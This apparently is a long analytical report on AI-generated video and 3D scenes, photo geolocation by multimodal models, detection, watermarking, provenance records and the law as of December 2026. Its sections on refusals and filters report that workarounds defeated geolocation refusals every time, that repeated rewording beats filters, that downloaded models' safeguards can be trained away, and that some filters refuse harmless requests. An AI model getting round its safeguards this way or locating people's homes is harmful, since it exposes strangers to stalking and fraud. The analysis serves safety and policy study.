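Investigators are more confident that an event happened when several videos show it from different angles and the landmarks match. Suppose three accounts post videos of an explosion on the village square with the café. Each video shows a different side of the square, and the café and the neighbouring buildings are in the right places in all three.

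The value of the second and third videos depends on whether they are independent. In terms of odds,

odds after = odds before × P(videos | real event) / P(videos | forgery)

As an invented example, suppose the investigators start with odds of 1 to 20 that the explosion happened, and that any one such video is ten times as likely to appear if it did as if it didn't. Three independent videos multiply the odds by 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000, giving 50 to 1, or a probability of 98%. But if a forger has built the square from one real photograph, extra angles are easy to add. The second and third videos are then about as likely under a forgery as under a real event, so they multiply the odds by 1. That leaves odds of 10 to 20, or a probability of 33%.

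Generated scenes therefore weaken three checks:

- Agreement between the videos means less, because a finished splat scene looks the same from every side by construction.
- A match with the real square means less wherever the forger had a photograph. Geolocation, which identifies the place in a picture, would confirm the square but not the explosion.
- The number of accounts means less, since one person can run all three or pass the clips to others.

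Some visual checks still work in part. An investigator can compare the invented houses opposite the café with the real ones, or take a new photograph from where the second camera supposedly stood and look for errors in the distances. A forger with two or three photographs can avoid many of these errors. Movement is harder to fake because systems such as Lyra 2.0 make only static scenes. The smoke and the fleeing people would have to be added separately and match second by second across all three videos.

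The most durable checks use information from outside the footage. A waiter, a fire crew and a hospital can each say whether there was an explosion, provided investigators find them without relying on names supplied by the people who posted the footage. Device records also help. Someone can edit the time and place stored in a video file, so the original phone, together with the mobile network's log of its location, is stronger evidence.

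Satellite images remain useful if they come straight from the company that took them. During the 2026 war, Iran's Tehran Times published a forged image of damage to an American radar site in Qatar. The forgery was made from a real picture of a naval base in Bahrain, with extra buildings at the edges, and Google's watermark checker showed that a Google tool had made at least part of it, according to AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* (2026). But genuine images can arrive late. Planet Labs, a satellite company, lengthened its delay in releasing images of the region from four days to two weeks, The Decoder reports. In the case of the square, investigators might have only witnesses and phones for the first two weeks.

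### Old footage and unchanged minds

Much deception doesn't need a generator. Weyand (2026) found that one widely shared video of a "new" attack in the Iran war was real footage of the Iranian missile strike on Israel in October 2024. The governor of Texas reposted a scene from the video game War Thunder as if it were combat. *AI clips, old footage add to Iran war misinformation* (Atkinson, 2026) found AI images and old, unrelated footage in the same wave of posts. A real video with a false caption has no visual faults to find and costs nothing to make, so better generators add almost nothing to this kind of deception.

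The evidence on persuasion is weak as well. Strategists told NHPR that the AI ads of 2026 hadn't swayed voters, partly because many were absurd. One showed Democrats in Greek armour inside a Trojan horse. A voter in Dallas remembered thinking that such ads were clearly fake, but none of their details. These are impressions, and election results don't show whether the ads worked. Many of the candidates the ads supported lost, but Ken Paxton, whose campaign in Texas used an AI video of his rival dancing with a Democrat, won that primary and then lost the general election. The four detection studies measure whether people recognise a fake, and in one case whether they would share it, but not whether it changes what they believe.

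Some harms don't depend on belief, so the sceptical argument applies much less to them. A person can lose a job or a friendship over a sexual video of them even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake. Fakes can also discredit true footage. Five days into the war, European broadcasters' fact-checkers were already seeing people dismiss real images as false, according to EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines*. Professional editors at Der Spiegel, Die Zeit and Süddeutsche Zeitung made the opposite mistake, publishing AI-generated images that had reached them through an Iranian agency network.

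## Locating places and people from pictures

Multimodal models can now do much of an investigator's geolocation work, even on ordinary photographs whose owners never meant to reveal where they were. Deleting the GPS coordinates from the file doesn't prevent this, because the model infers the location from the visible scene.

### How clues narrow the area

Any one clue in a photo fits many places. Vegetation suggests a climate, road markings a group of countries, and building styles a region. Suppose the plants in a photo fit one town in five worldwide, the road markings one in ten and the roofs one in five. If the clues were independent, one town in 250 would fit all three. In practice more towns remain, because certain roofs and plants tend to occur together. A readable shop name can then identify the town, and the tool loop lets a model crop the sign, read it and search the web for the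 name.

*Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examined which clues a model cited when it was right. Signs appeared in 69% of the photos it placed within 1 km, and small street fittings in 66%. For photos it placed only roughly, the common clues were landscape type, plants and climate.

Web search mainly helps pin down a photo's location to within a few kilometres. GPT-5-mini came within 1 km for 7.6% of photos when simply asked where they were taken, and for 17.0% when told to list the clues first and then search the web from country down to street. The share within 25 km rose proportionally less, from 39% to 48%.

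Searches can also mislead models. *REVERSE* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes some that crop the wrong part of a picture and follow the search results to the wrong place, and others that find the right place but can't tell it from lookalikes.

### Results on ordinary photos

Shi and colleagues collected 525 outdoor photos from around the world and removed famous landmarks and anything that directly gave away the location. The table compares their results with those of three open models on older test sets. REVERSE has 4 billion weights and uses zoom and search. The model in *GeoMetric* (2026) has 8 billion weights, as does Qwen3-VL-8B, which had no extra training for the task.

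| Test photos | Model | Within 1 km (%) | Within 25 km (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 525 photos without landmarks | Gemini-3-Flash (closed) | 25.7 | 58.5 |
| 525 photos without landmarks | GPT-5-mini (closed) | 17.0 | 48.4 |
| Im2GPS3k | REVERSE (open) | 22.5 | 48.3 |
| Im2GPS3k | Qwen3-VL-8B (open), no further training | 10.5 | 37.2 |
| IM2GPS | GeoMetric (open) | 24.9 | 51.1 |

The open models' scores appear close to those of the closed models, but the open models were tested on easier photos. The older test sets contain many landmarks, and *LocationAgent* (2026) warns that models may have seen such public photos in training. On YFCC4k, a set with fewer landmarks, REVERSE placed only 27.5% of photos within 25 km of where they were taken.

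Gemini's median error was 9 km, but its average error was 521 km. Most guesses were fairly close, and a few were on the wrong continent.

The security company McAfee found much higher accuracy than Shi and colleagues did. Two downloadable models, Gemma3 27B and Qwen3 VL 30B, named the right city and country for 87% and 91% of 21,000 travel photos, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Thanks to AI, your vacation photos may be helping scammers target you*. Tourists tend to photograph recognisable places, which probably explains much of the difference. Popular Science's *What to remove from photos before posting online* describes a small trial with the same effect, in which three chatbots recognised the Strand in London but could name only the country for an empty road in Russia.

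### Compared with skilled people

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoGuesser Bench*, compared 23 models with finalists of the world championship in GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where a street-level image comes from. If d is the distance from the true place in kilometres, a guess scores

score = 5,000 · exp(−d / 1,492)

Over 42 championship rounds, the better of the two finalists' guesses averaged 4,770 points, the score for a guess 70 km off. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points (207 km). Its average rose to 4,646 (about 110 km) when it could look around but not move along the street.

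The comparison is uneven because the players had one minute and a map to click on, while the models had up to 40 steps but had to state coordinates without a map. The human score also uses the better of two guesses, which makes it higher than one expert would get.

Many models lost points by not answering. An unanswered round scores zero, which lowers a 42-round average by up to 119 points. The open model Kimi K2.5 averaged 2,016 points without web search and 3,999 with it, largely because it stopped replying that it didn't know. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4,551 with web search. Closed models still lead in most such comparisons, though *Learning to Wander* (2026) describes the gap as narrowing. *GeoVista* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that its open model performs about as well as GPT-5 on most measures.

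Models are clearly better than untrained people at locating photos. *Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared models with 268 people on 500 photos taken in California. The people could search the internet but had little or no experience of geolocation. The last column uses the 564-metre radius that California's privacy law treats as a precise location.

| | Gave a usable address (%) | Median error when answering (km) | Within 564 metres (% of all photos) |
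|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people | 99.1 | 37.2 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5 | 78.4 | 4.4 | 17.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.5 | 4.6 | 19.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (open) | 88.8 | 30.9 | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 24.0 | 30.0 | 5.3 |

How much a model helps therefore depends on who uses it. Someone with no skill gets roughly three times as many precise locations with the best closed models, but hardly more with the open Llama 4 Maverick. A skilled volunteer gains less. In September 2026, Anthropic said its models were approaching "superhuman capabilities for geolocating outdoor photos". Postma and Ramalho tested that claim for the investigative group Bellingcat in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* (2026) and concluded that the models had improved greatly but people remain key. In June 2025, Google Lens, an ordinary image search tool, still beat most models in Bellingcat's tests, according to GIJN's *Updated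 Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*.

A determined person can locate someone from a picture without a model. In 2019, a stalker found a Japanese singer's home from reflections in her eyes in a selfie. Luo and colleagues recreated such cases with photos of reflections in cars and glass. These photos were the hardest for the models, which placed only 3.5% of them within 564 metres of the correct location.

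The larger change is that locating photos in bulk is now cheap. Shi and colleagues' method costs less than 20 cents per photo with Gemini-3-Flash, so 1,000 photos cost under $200. An expert working at the championship's pace of one minute per photo would need almost 17 hours. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* lists tracking and gendered threats among the risks, and cheap bulk processing matters most for these. A stalker could already spend a weekend locating one target, but a scammer could not do that for thousands.

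### What a 3D model of the place adds

A 3D model adds to a map location by letting someone view the place from positions where nobody took a photograph. World Labs used Atlas to reconstruct Stanford University's Main Quad from between 2 and 25 ground-level photos, then generated views from high above the campus. Such views can help an investigator compare a street scene with a satellite image. A private house would be a harder test, because Stanford is one of the most photographed campuses in the world and Atlas may have learned its appearance in training.

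World Labs also advertises Atlas for inspecting progress on a construction site. This can work for the walls in the photographs, but the model has to invent the rest. If a site manager photographs only the front of a building, where the windows are in, the model would probably generate a back with finished windows too. The client would see no line between the photographed and invented parts, and might approve a payment for work that nobody has done. Clients become less likely to notice such errors as generators improve.

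More photos help only if they show the part in question. A crack in the back wall won't appear in twenty photos of the front. For an inspection, the software should mark or leave blank every surface that no photo shows, and the client should receive the original photos with their dates.

Atlas can also take a moving scene filmed by three to five ordinary cameras, freeze it and show it from a new angle. That could help an investigator work out who stood where. But the new view contains guesses about anything hidden from all the cameras, so it could show a hidden hand with or without a weapon. The view can suggest where to look for evidence, but it isn't evidence of what happened.

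### Recognising people and copying them

A model can infer a country from a road it has never seen, but a face doesn't indicate a name, so software has to compare a stranger's face with pictures that are already named. The number of wrong matches grows with the size of that collection. If a system wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons, a search through 10 million faces returns an average of ten wrong people, whether or not the right person is in the collection. A match therefore needs to be confirmed with evidence other than the face.

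Luo and colleagues put photos of recognisable people in private spaces in their highest risk category, because such photos link a person to an address. But the share of photos that models located to within 564 metres was 11 percentage points lower for private homes than for portraits taken in public, and about 3 points lower again when the photo of the home included a recognisable person.

Like a 3D scene built from one photo, a moving 3D likeness built from one portrait is partly invented. The portrait shows one side of the head and one expression, so the generator has to invent the other side, the teeth and the way the face moves in speech, based on other people's faces. The likeness is therefore more likely to convince strangers than relatives. A clip of the person turning and talking leaves less to invent.

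Strangers or their software usually carry out identity checks. The FBI has warned that criminals use synthetic images to support fraudulent identities, ConsumerAffairs reports, but the warning is not evidence of how often this works. To judge its own exposure, a bank needs to measure both the share of fakes its system accepts and the share of real customers it turns away, because a vendor can make either figure look good at the expense of the other.

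### Uses worth protecting

News verification is the best-documented legitimate use. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos*, models can supply useful clues about a place but can't replace fact-checkers. The models were better at identifying where a picture was taken than when or by whom, and a wrong location often led to a wrong date.

*GeoContext* (2026) reports that models rely on a user's location hints without judging how good those hints are, and that they confirm false claims about where a picture was taken. A fact-checker should therefore ask where a picture was taken before mentioning the place named in the caption.

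People also explain their conclusions better than models do. *GeoRC* (2026) collected the written reasoning of three champion-level GeoGuessr players. It argues that experts and machines may differ little in accuracy, but that others can check the experts' answers much more easily. This matters to editors, who can't publish a location just because a model gave it.

A photo sent by a missing person could give searchers a starting area. A guess accurate to within 1 km leaves about 3 square kilometres to search, and one accurate to within 25 km leaves almost 2,000. Gemini's average error is 521 km, and one bad guess could send a team to the wrong country, so searchers should treat the result as one lead among several.

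A blind person can already get their rough location from a phone. A model could help with the last few metres, for example by identifying which door belongs to the clinic. Photo geolocation benchmarks don't measure this. Naming the building next door is an error of about 80 metres, which is within every distance threshold and so counts as correct.

### Refusals

Some companies train their hosted models to refuse to identify where a photo was taken. *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* argues that a blanket restriction can't distinguish valid uses from malicious ones. A request to locate a public monument differs from a request to locate someone's bedroom window, even if the wording is the same.

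Refusals also vary between models. In Luo and colleagues' test, GPT-5 gave a usable address for 78% of the photos and Claude Opus 4 for 24%. Claude Opus 4's reluctance hides its ability, because it placed 22% of the photos it did answer within 564 metres, the same share as GPT-5. It may, however, have answered the easier ones.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 complied with 29% of direct requests for coordinates and with a larger share of less explicit ones. Over 94% of the refusals by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 still described the clues in the picture, which a person could use to continue the search. Attempts to get around the refusals succeeded every time, so refusal mostly stops casual requests.

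A company's policy against locating people doesn't bind downloaded models, since whoever runs the model can remove the instructions or train the refusals away. The company also can't see the requests, so it can't suspend an account that looks up hundreds of strangers' homes.

Downloadable models are poor at judging how much to reveal, even when nobody has tampered with them. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, tested four of them on photos where the right answer was no location, a city or country, or an exact place. The models chose the right level for 33 to 47% of the photos, when random guessing would get about a third. Adding a privacy policy to the prompt raised or lowered accuracy by less than five points. With Llama 3.2, it reduced the share of answers that revealed too much from 41% to 24%, but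 raised the share that revealed too little from 21% to 41%. The researchers' method, which adjusts the model's internal signals as it writes, raised accuracy to between 54 and 59% on three of the models, but it only helps if the person running the model chooses to use it.

### Changing the photo before posting

Since the owner of a photo can't control which model someone uses on it, the remaining defence is to alter the photo. Removing revealing details helps only partly, because a model can use the clues that remain. In Shi and colleagues' test, erasing such details reduced the share of photos that GPT-5-mini placed within 1 km of their true location from 17.0% to 10.9%, and the share within 25 km only from 48.4% to 44.0%. In *GeoCloak* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the model still identified a photo of Columbus, Ohio, after the most telling shopfront was removed.

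Replacing clues with false ones works much better. Shi and colleagues' software picks a distant place with a similar landscape and edits about three details in the photo to match it. The share of photos located to within 1 km fell to 2.5%, and the share located to within 25 km fell to 9.1%. The process costs about 6 cents per photo.

Editing one photo doesn't protect a whole account. At the 25.7% success rate Gemini achieved, it would have about a 95% chance of placing at least one of ten unedited photos from different places within 1 km. Limiting who can see the photos protects all of them, and waiting until after a trip to post keeps a scammer from using the traveller's current location.

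Adding false clues to a photo to hide its location can also harm other people. If a photo with an altered street sign later becomes evidence of an accident or a crime, the edit will mislead investigators too. Anyone who uses this defence should keep the original photo.

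## Detection, labelling and safeguards

Altering a photo as a safeguard helps only people who do it before posting. Everyone else depends on the companies that run the generators and the platforms that host the output. A company can filter requests, hide a watermark in the output or attach a signed record of the file's origin. A platform or newsroom can run a detector, a program that estimates whether a clip came from a generator.

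### Filters on requests and results

A filter can check the user's words and pictures before generation, the finished clip afterwards, or both. Google screens all inputs and outputs in Project Genie, the service through which subscribers use Genie 4.

Seedance 2.0 shows why checking inputs matters. 劉's *AI視頻革命雙刃劍* describes a test in which the model produced a voice very like that of the video-maker Pan Tianhong from a single photograph of him, with no text or recording. In February 2026, ByteDance's services did not accept pictures of real people as references, according to Sing Tao Headline's *Seedance2.0｜AI生成逼真港產片式《龍珠》 真人素材應用煞停* (2026). In two of the company's apps, users could put themselves in a video after recording their own face and voice as proof of identity. These restrictions block the easiest way to fake a particular person, but a face filter is not designed to block a photo of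 someone's house.

Filters also block harmless requests. In *AI video supertest*, dantaylorwatt asked several generators for a scene involving an initialled ring. Seedance 2.0 refused, listing copyrighted characters, brands, real people and sensitive groups as possible reasons. Seedance 1.5 Pro, ByteDance's older model, made a video from the same prompt. If the older model's filter is also weaker against harmful requests, the new filter does little to prevent misuse while both models remain available.

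Users can also get past a filter by trying repeatedly. If a filter stops 95% of attempts and a user tries 20 different wordings, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, assuming the attempts are independent. The real figure depends on how similar the wordings are. A provider can lower it by suspending accounts after repeated refusals.

Live worlds are harder to filter than finished clips, which a provider can hold back until the check is complete. In a live session, a filter that examines one frame per second can let a second of footage through before it stops the session. In Genie 4, the same typed instruction can also be harmless in one scene and harmful in another. "Make the crowd run" suits a marathon, but in a copy of a real square it could produce a fake emergency.

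### Watermarks

A watermark is a pattern of small changes to pixels or sound that people don't notice but the right detection software can find. Google adds its own watermark, SynthID, to all video and audio from Project Genie.

An invented example shows how the matching works. Suppose the watermark consists of 48 bits, each 0 or 1, and the checker reports a watermark if at least 41 of them match a secret key. In a clip without the watermark, each bit matches by luck half the time, so the chance of a false alarm is

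[C(48, 41) + C(48, 42) + … + C(48, 48)] / 2⁴⁸ ≈ 3 in 10 million

where C(48, k) is the number of ways to choose k bits out of 48. If compression leaves each bit with a 95% chance of being right, the checker finds the watermark in more than 99% of marked clips. If heavy editing lowers that chance to 75%, it finds only about 6%.

Finding a watermark is strong evidence that a clip was generated. Not finding one is only weak evidence that the clip is real, partly because the check misses every clip from a generator that doesn't use the watermark. Suppose an editor thinks a clip is equally likely to be real or generated, and 40% of generated clips carry a watermark that the editor's checker can still read. If the check finds nothing, the probability that the clip is generated falls only from 50% to 37.5%.

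A forger may also copy an AI watermark onto real footage to discredit it. In a war where people already dismiss real images as fake, this could do as much damage as fake footage.

Generated 3D scenes are also hard to watermark. A watermark in the frames of a video may not survive if someone builds splats from those frames, because the fitting process averages small differences between them. If a system outputs splats directly, there are no frames to mark until a viewer renders the scene, so the developer would have to mark the splats in a way that is detectable from every angle.

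### Signed records of origin

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group, publishes a standard called C2PA for records that travel with a file. The record works as follows:

1. The camera, editing program or generator writes a list of facts about the file, such as the tool, the time and the edits.
2. It adds a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that no longer matches if anyone changes them.
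3. It signs the list with a private key. A certificate links that key to a company or device.
4. The viewer's software recomputes the hash and checks the signature.

An edited video with an old record fails the fourth step, but a video with no record doesn't fail any step. The record is easy to remove, since a screenshot doesn't include it and many platforms delete it when they compress an upload. A developer can reduce this problem by putting an identifier in a watermark, so that software can find a stored copy of the record.

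The signature shows who signed the file, not whether the scene in it happened. A camera can take a signed photograph of a screen that shows a fake. The signing device can also be at fault. Nikon revoked its certificates in 2025 after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign a picture the camera had not taken.

Signed records from three phones would make the three videos of an explosion on the village square harder to forge, because the forger would need three working devices or their keys. Many cameras still don't sign anything, so investigators can't treat missing records as evidence of forgery.

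### Detectors

Watermarks and signed records work only if the generator or camera adds them, but a detector can check clips that have neither. Its developer trains a network on real and generated clips until the network can separate them, usually by faint patterns in texture, noise or motion.

A detector trained on real and generated clips learns whatever separates the two groups. This may be a trace that one generator leaves and a new one doesn't, or even a difference in resolution between the two collections. Compression also removes fine detail, which contains many of the traces, and adds patterns of its own to real footage. A detector's score on clean clips from familiar generators therefore doesn't predict its performance on clips from a social network.

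Accuracy is also a misleading measure when fakes are rare. Suppose a detector is right about 95% of generated clips and 95% of real ones, and 1 clip in 100 is generated. Out of 10,000 clips:

| | Generated | Real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 flagged clips (16%) are fakes. A program that called every clip real would be more accurate, at 99%, but would catch no fakes. For half of the flagged clips to be fakes, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 1%.

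The same detector is much more useful to a newsroom that examines only suspicious clips. If half of those clips are generated, 95% of its flags are right. On a platform, it can still cut the work of human reviewers, who would find 95 of the 100 fakes by watching 590 clips instead of 10,000. Automatic removal would be a mistake because it would delete about five real clips for every fake.

Running a second detector helps only if it makes different errors from the first. If their errors were independent, about 90 fakes and 25 real clips would be flagged by both, so 78% of the clips that both flagged would be fake. Detectors trained on similar footage probably share many errors, so the real figure is somewhere between 16% and 78%.

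A buyer can test a detector like this:

1. Choose real clips, and make generated ones with a model that came out after the detector's training. Start them from frames of the real clips so that the subject doesn't give the answer away.
2. Give all the clips the same length, resolution and file format.
3. Set the detector's threshold so that it flags 1% of the real clips, and record the share of fakes it catches.
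4. Compress all the clips as the platform would, and repeat the test without changing the threshold.

Suppose a hypothetical detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real clips before compression. After compression, it catches 55% of fakes and wrongly flags 4% of real clips. In a feed where 1 clip in 100 is generated, the share of flags that are correct falls from 48% to 12%. A seller who reports only the results before compression leaves out the ones that matter to a platform.

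### Quality and safety in the Hong Kong study

In October 2026, researchers at the University of Hong Kong's business school published a comparison of video models, with separate scores for quality and safety. It covered 12 models, according to 72news.ru. The quality test measured visual consistency, physical realism, aesthetics, instruction following, sound quality and how well the sound matched the picture.

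ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 Pro came first on all six, according to Inc. Russia. It scored 3.84 out of 5 for its pictures, compared with 3.47 for Google's Veo 3.1 and 3.27 for OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro. Including sound, the scores were 3.86, 3.51 and 3.35. Seedance came sixth in the safety test. MiniMax's Hailuo-2.3 came first in that test and ninth for quality.

The safety test measured how the models responded to requests involving misinformation, violence, discrimination, illegal acts and copyright infringement. These responses depend mainly on the service's filters and the model's training, so a watermark that survives compression would not improve the score.

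The rankings don't establish a trade-off between quality and safety, since they single out only two of the 12 models. A weak generator can also appear safe if it tries to make a violent scene and fails, unless the scorers separate failures from refusals. A service that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test of only harmful requests, so a buyer should test harmless requests too.

In an interview reported in Sina's *港大重磅视频AI测评出炉* (2026), the laboratory's director, Zhenhui Jack Jiang, said Chinese models now lead by a wide margin in video, more clearly than in reasoning or image understanding. He also said gaps in safety will hamper them in Europe and America. The test results fit his claim about video, but his claim about safety is less clear because the safest model in the test is also Chinese.

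Hailuo's first place also doesn't apply to H3, a different model whose weights MiniMax published in July. Anyone who runs H3 at home decides which filters to use.

### What remains after a download

| Safeguard | On a hosted service | On downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on requests or results | The provider controls it | The user can leave it out |
| Refusals trained into the model | The provider controls them | Further training can remove them |
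| Watermark added after generation | The provider controls it | The user can skip the step |
| Watermark trained into the weights | The provider controls it | Further training can weaken it |
| Signed record | The provider attaches it | The user can delete it or never create it |
| Detector on a platform | Works without the generator's help | Works without the generator's help |

Only the safeguard in the last row is outside the user's control, and it is the least reliable of the six. Default safeguards still have some value, because many people never change the settings.

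Withholding a component mostly delays others until they build a substitute, as the free replacement for H3's script module showed. A developer gains more from withholding a part that is expensive to rebuild, such as a large network, than from withholding a set of instructions. In either case, the developer can't take back files that are already published.

A licence deters people who have something to lose. A film studio won't build a business on a model it has no right to use, but an anonymous harasser can ignore the terms. A regional exclusion like MiniMax's may also let a developer avoid the excluded region's law while copies of the model still circulate there.

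The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of the 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to The Indian Express (*China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*). Only nine of the 31 had results published at or before launch. The firm counted specific results for a named model, such as tests of harmful output or resistance to attempts to get round refusals, and ignored general statements that a model was safe.

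The nine companies include Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun, whose models appear throughout the research on image agents and video. The count covers both closed and open releases, and companies may have tested in private. The count also makes the record look worse than it is if many of the 857 releases are size variants of the same models. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers.

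Chinese state-backed testers have examined some open models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes July 2025 tests of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, in which CAICT rated nine as medium risk and two as high risk. CAICT anonymises most of its results, so a developer choosing a model often can't tell which ones had problems.

Some open and closed developers, in China and elsewhere, have poor safety practices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives failing grades to DeepSeek, the French company Mistral and xAI. DeepSeek and Mistral publish weights, while xAI runs Grok as a hosted service. The index grades whole companies, so it is weak evidence about any single video model.

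The case for open release is strong on privacy, cost and scrutiny. A shop or hospital can process pictures without sending them to anyone. Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate* reports an argument by the China specialist Samm Sacks that what matters is who owns and operates the server a model runs on, not who made the model. This addresses the worry about data going to China but not the worry about misuse, because someone who wants to make abusive videos at home also owns the server.

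Open weights also help researchers examine the models and counter their misuse. For example, researchers needed open models to measure what individual crops contributed to an answer. Detector developers can generate training clips from an open model without a provider's filters or limits. Withdrawing open models would lose these benefits without removing the copies already in circulation.

The benefits and risks of open release differ by kind of model. General image reasoners have many ordinary uses, and today's open ones give a stalker little more than a search engine does. An open video generator that starts from a photograph of a real person can be used to severely harm that person, and no later update can prevent this. Developers of such generators have good reason to test whether they produce sexual images of real people before release, and to publish the results.

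### The law in December 2026

Four sets of rules matter most, and they put their duties on different people:

| Law | Model makers and services | Platforms | People who post |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Mark output so that software can detect it | No separate duty | Professional users must disclose deepfakes |
| China's labelling measures | Add visible labels and hidden ones in the file | Check files and label posts | Declare AI content |
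| US Take It Down Act | None | Remove reported intimate images within 48 hours | Publishing such images is a crime |
| California AI Transparency Act | Provide a free detection tool and hidden marks | Preserve and show origin data from 2027 | None |

**The European Union.** The AI Act applies to companies anywhere that place AI systems on the EU market, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to meet the marking requirement, while systems launched from that date in August had to comply immediately, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

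The EU AI Act requires anyone who makes a deepfake with AI to disclose it, unless the use is private and non-professional. It defines a deepfake as generated or altered images, sound or video that resemble real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. For evidently artistic or satirical works, a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work is enough. Article 50 also applies to free and open-source systems, although it is less clear who must comply when a developer publishes only weights and someone else builds the system.

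On 10 June, the EU finished a voluntary code on how to meet these duties, which companies can follow to show that they comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Signatories also commit to human review or editorial control of publications, and media companies can rely on their existing editorial procedures, according to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

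The maximum fine for breaking Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The figure 劉 gives for unlabelled deepfakes, €35 million or 7%, applies instead to prohibited practices. The EU added to the list of prohibited practices in July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and the additions reportedly include systems that make intimate images of people without their consent.

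China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. Services must put a visible label on a video's opening frame and hide data identifying the provider in the file. Platforms read this data and label the post as AI-generated. If the data is missing but the user declares that the content is AI-generated, the label says it may be. If there are only other traces of AI generation, the label says it is suspected. Users can ask a service for a copy without the visible label, but they must then label it themselves, and the service must keep a record. The measures forbid maliciously removing or forging labels.

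In the United States, the Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, made it a federal crime to publish an intimate image of a person without their consent, whether the image is real or generated. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a process for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act places no duties on the companies that make the generators. It covers generated images only if a reasonable person couldn't tell them from authentic ones, so an obvious fake can fall outside it even when it humiliates the victim.

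**California.** The state's transparency law applies to generators with more than a million monthly users. A 2025 amendment moved its start to 2 August 2026. Providers have to offer a free tool that checks whether their system made a file, and put hidden marks in images, video and sound. They also have to require licensees to keep the marks, and withdraw the licence from any who remove them. Because withdrawing a licence doesn't delete a model that has already been downloaded, the amendment also forbids sites that host models for download to knowingly offer generators that don't add the marks, from 1 January 2027.

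Enforcement is recent. EU authorities have had their powers since 2 August, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update*, but the duty for older systems took effect only days ago. China's internet regulator has penalised accounts for posting unlabelled AI content. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty, and Virginia and Oregon have gone to court over Grok.

### Where explorable scenes fit

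China's measures explicitly cover virtual scenes. A service must show a notice in the opening view and may repeat it while the visitor moves around. The EU's marking duty lists audio, images, video and text, and California's law lists images, video and audio. A Genie 4 session reaches the user as video, so it fits both lists.

A file of splats is a less clear case because it becomes an image only when a viewing program draws it, and that program is ordinary graphics software, often from another company. The scene's developer could put a mark in the file, but converting the splats to a mesh might remove it. The EU's disclosure duty is easier to apply because its definition of a deepfake includes places. An estate agent who publishes a generated walk-through of a real flat may have to disclose that it is generated if viewers would mistake the invented rooms for real ones.

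Even a properly labelled scene can mislead, because none of the four laws requires a developer to mark which parts a camera recorded and which the model generated.
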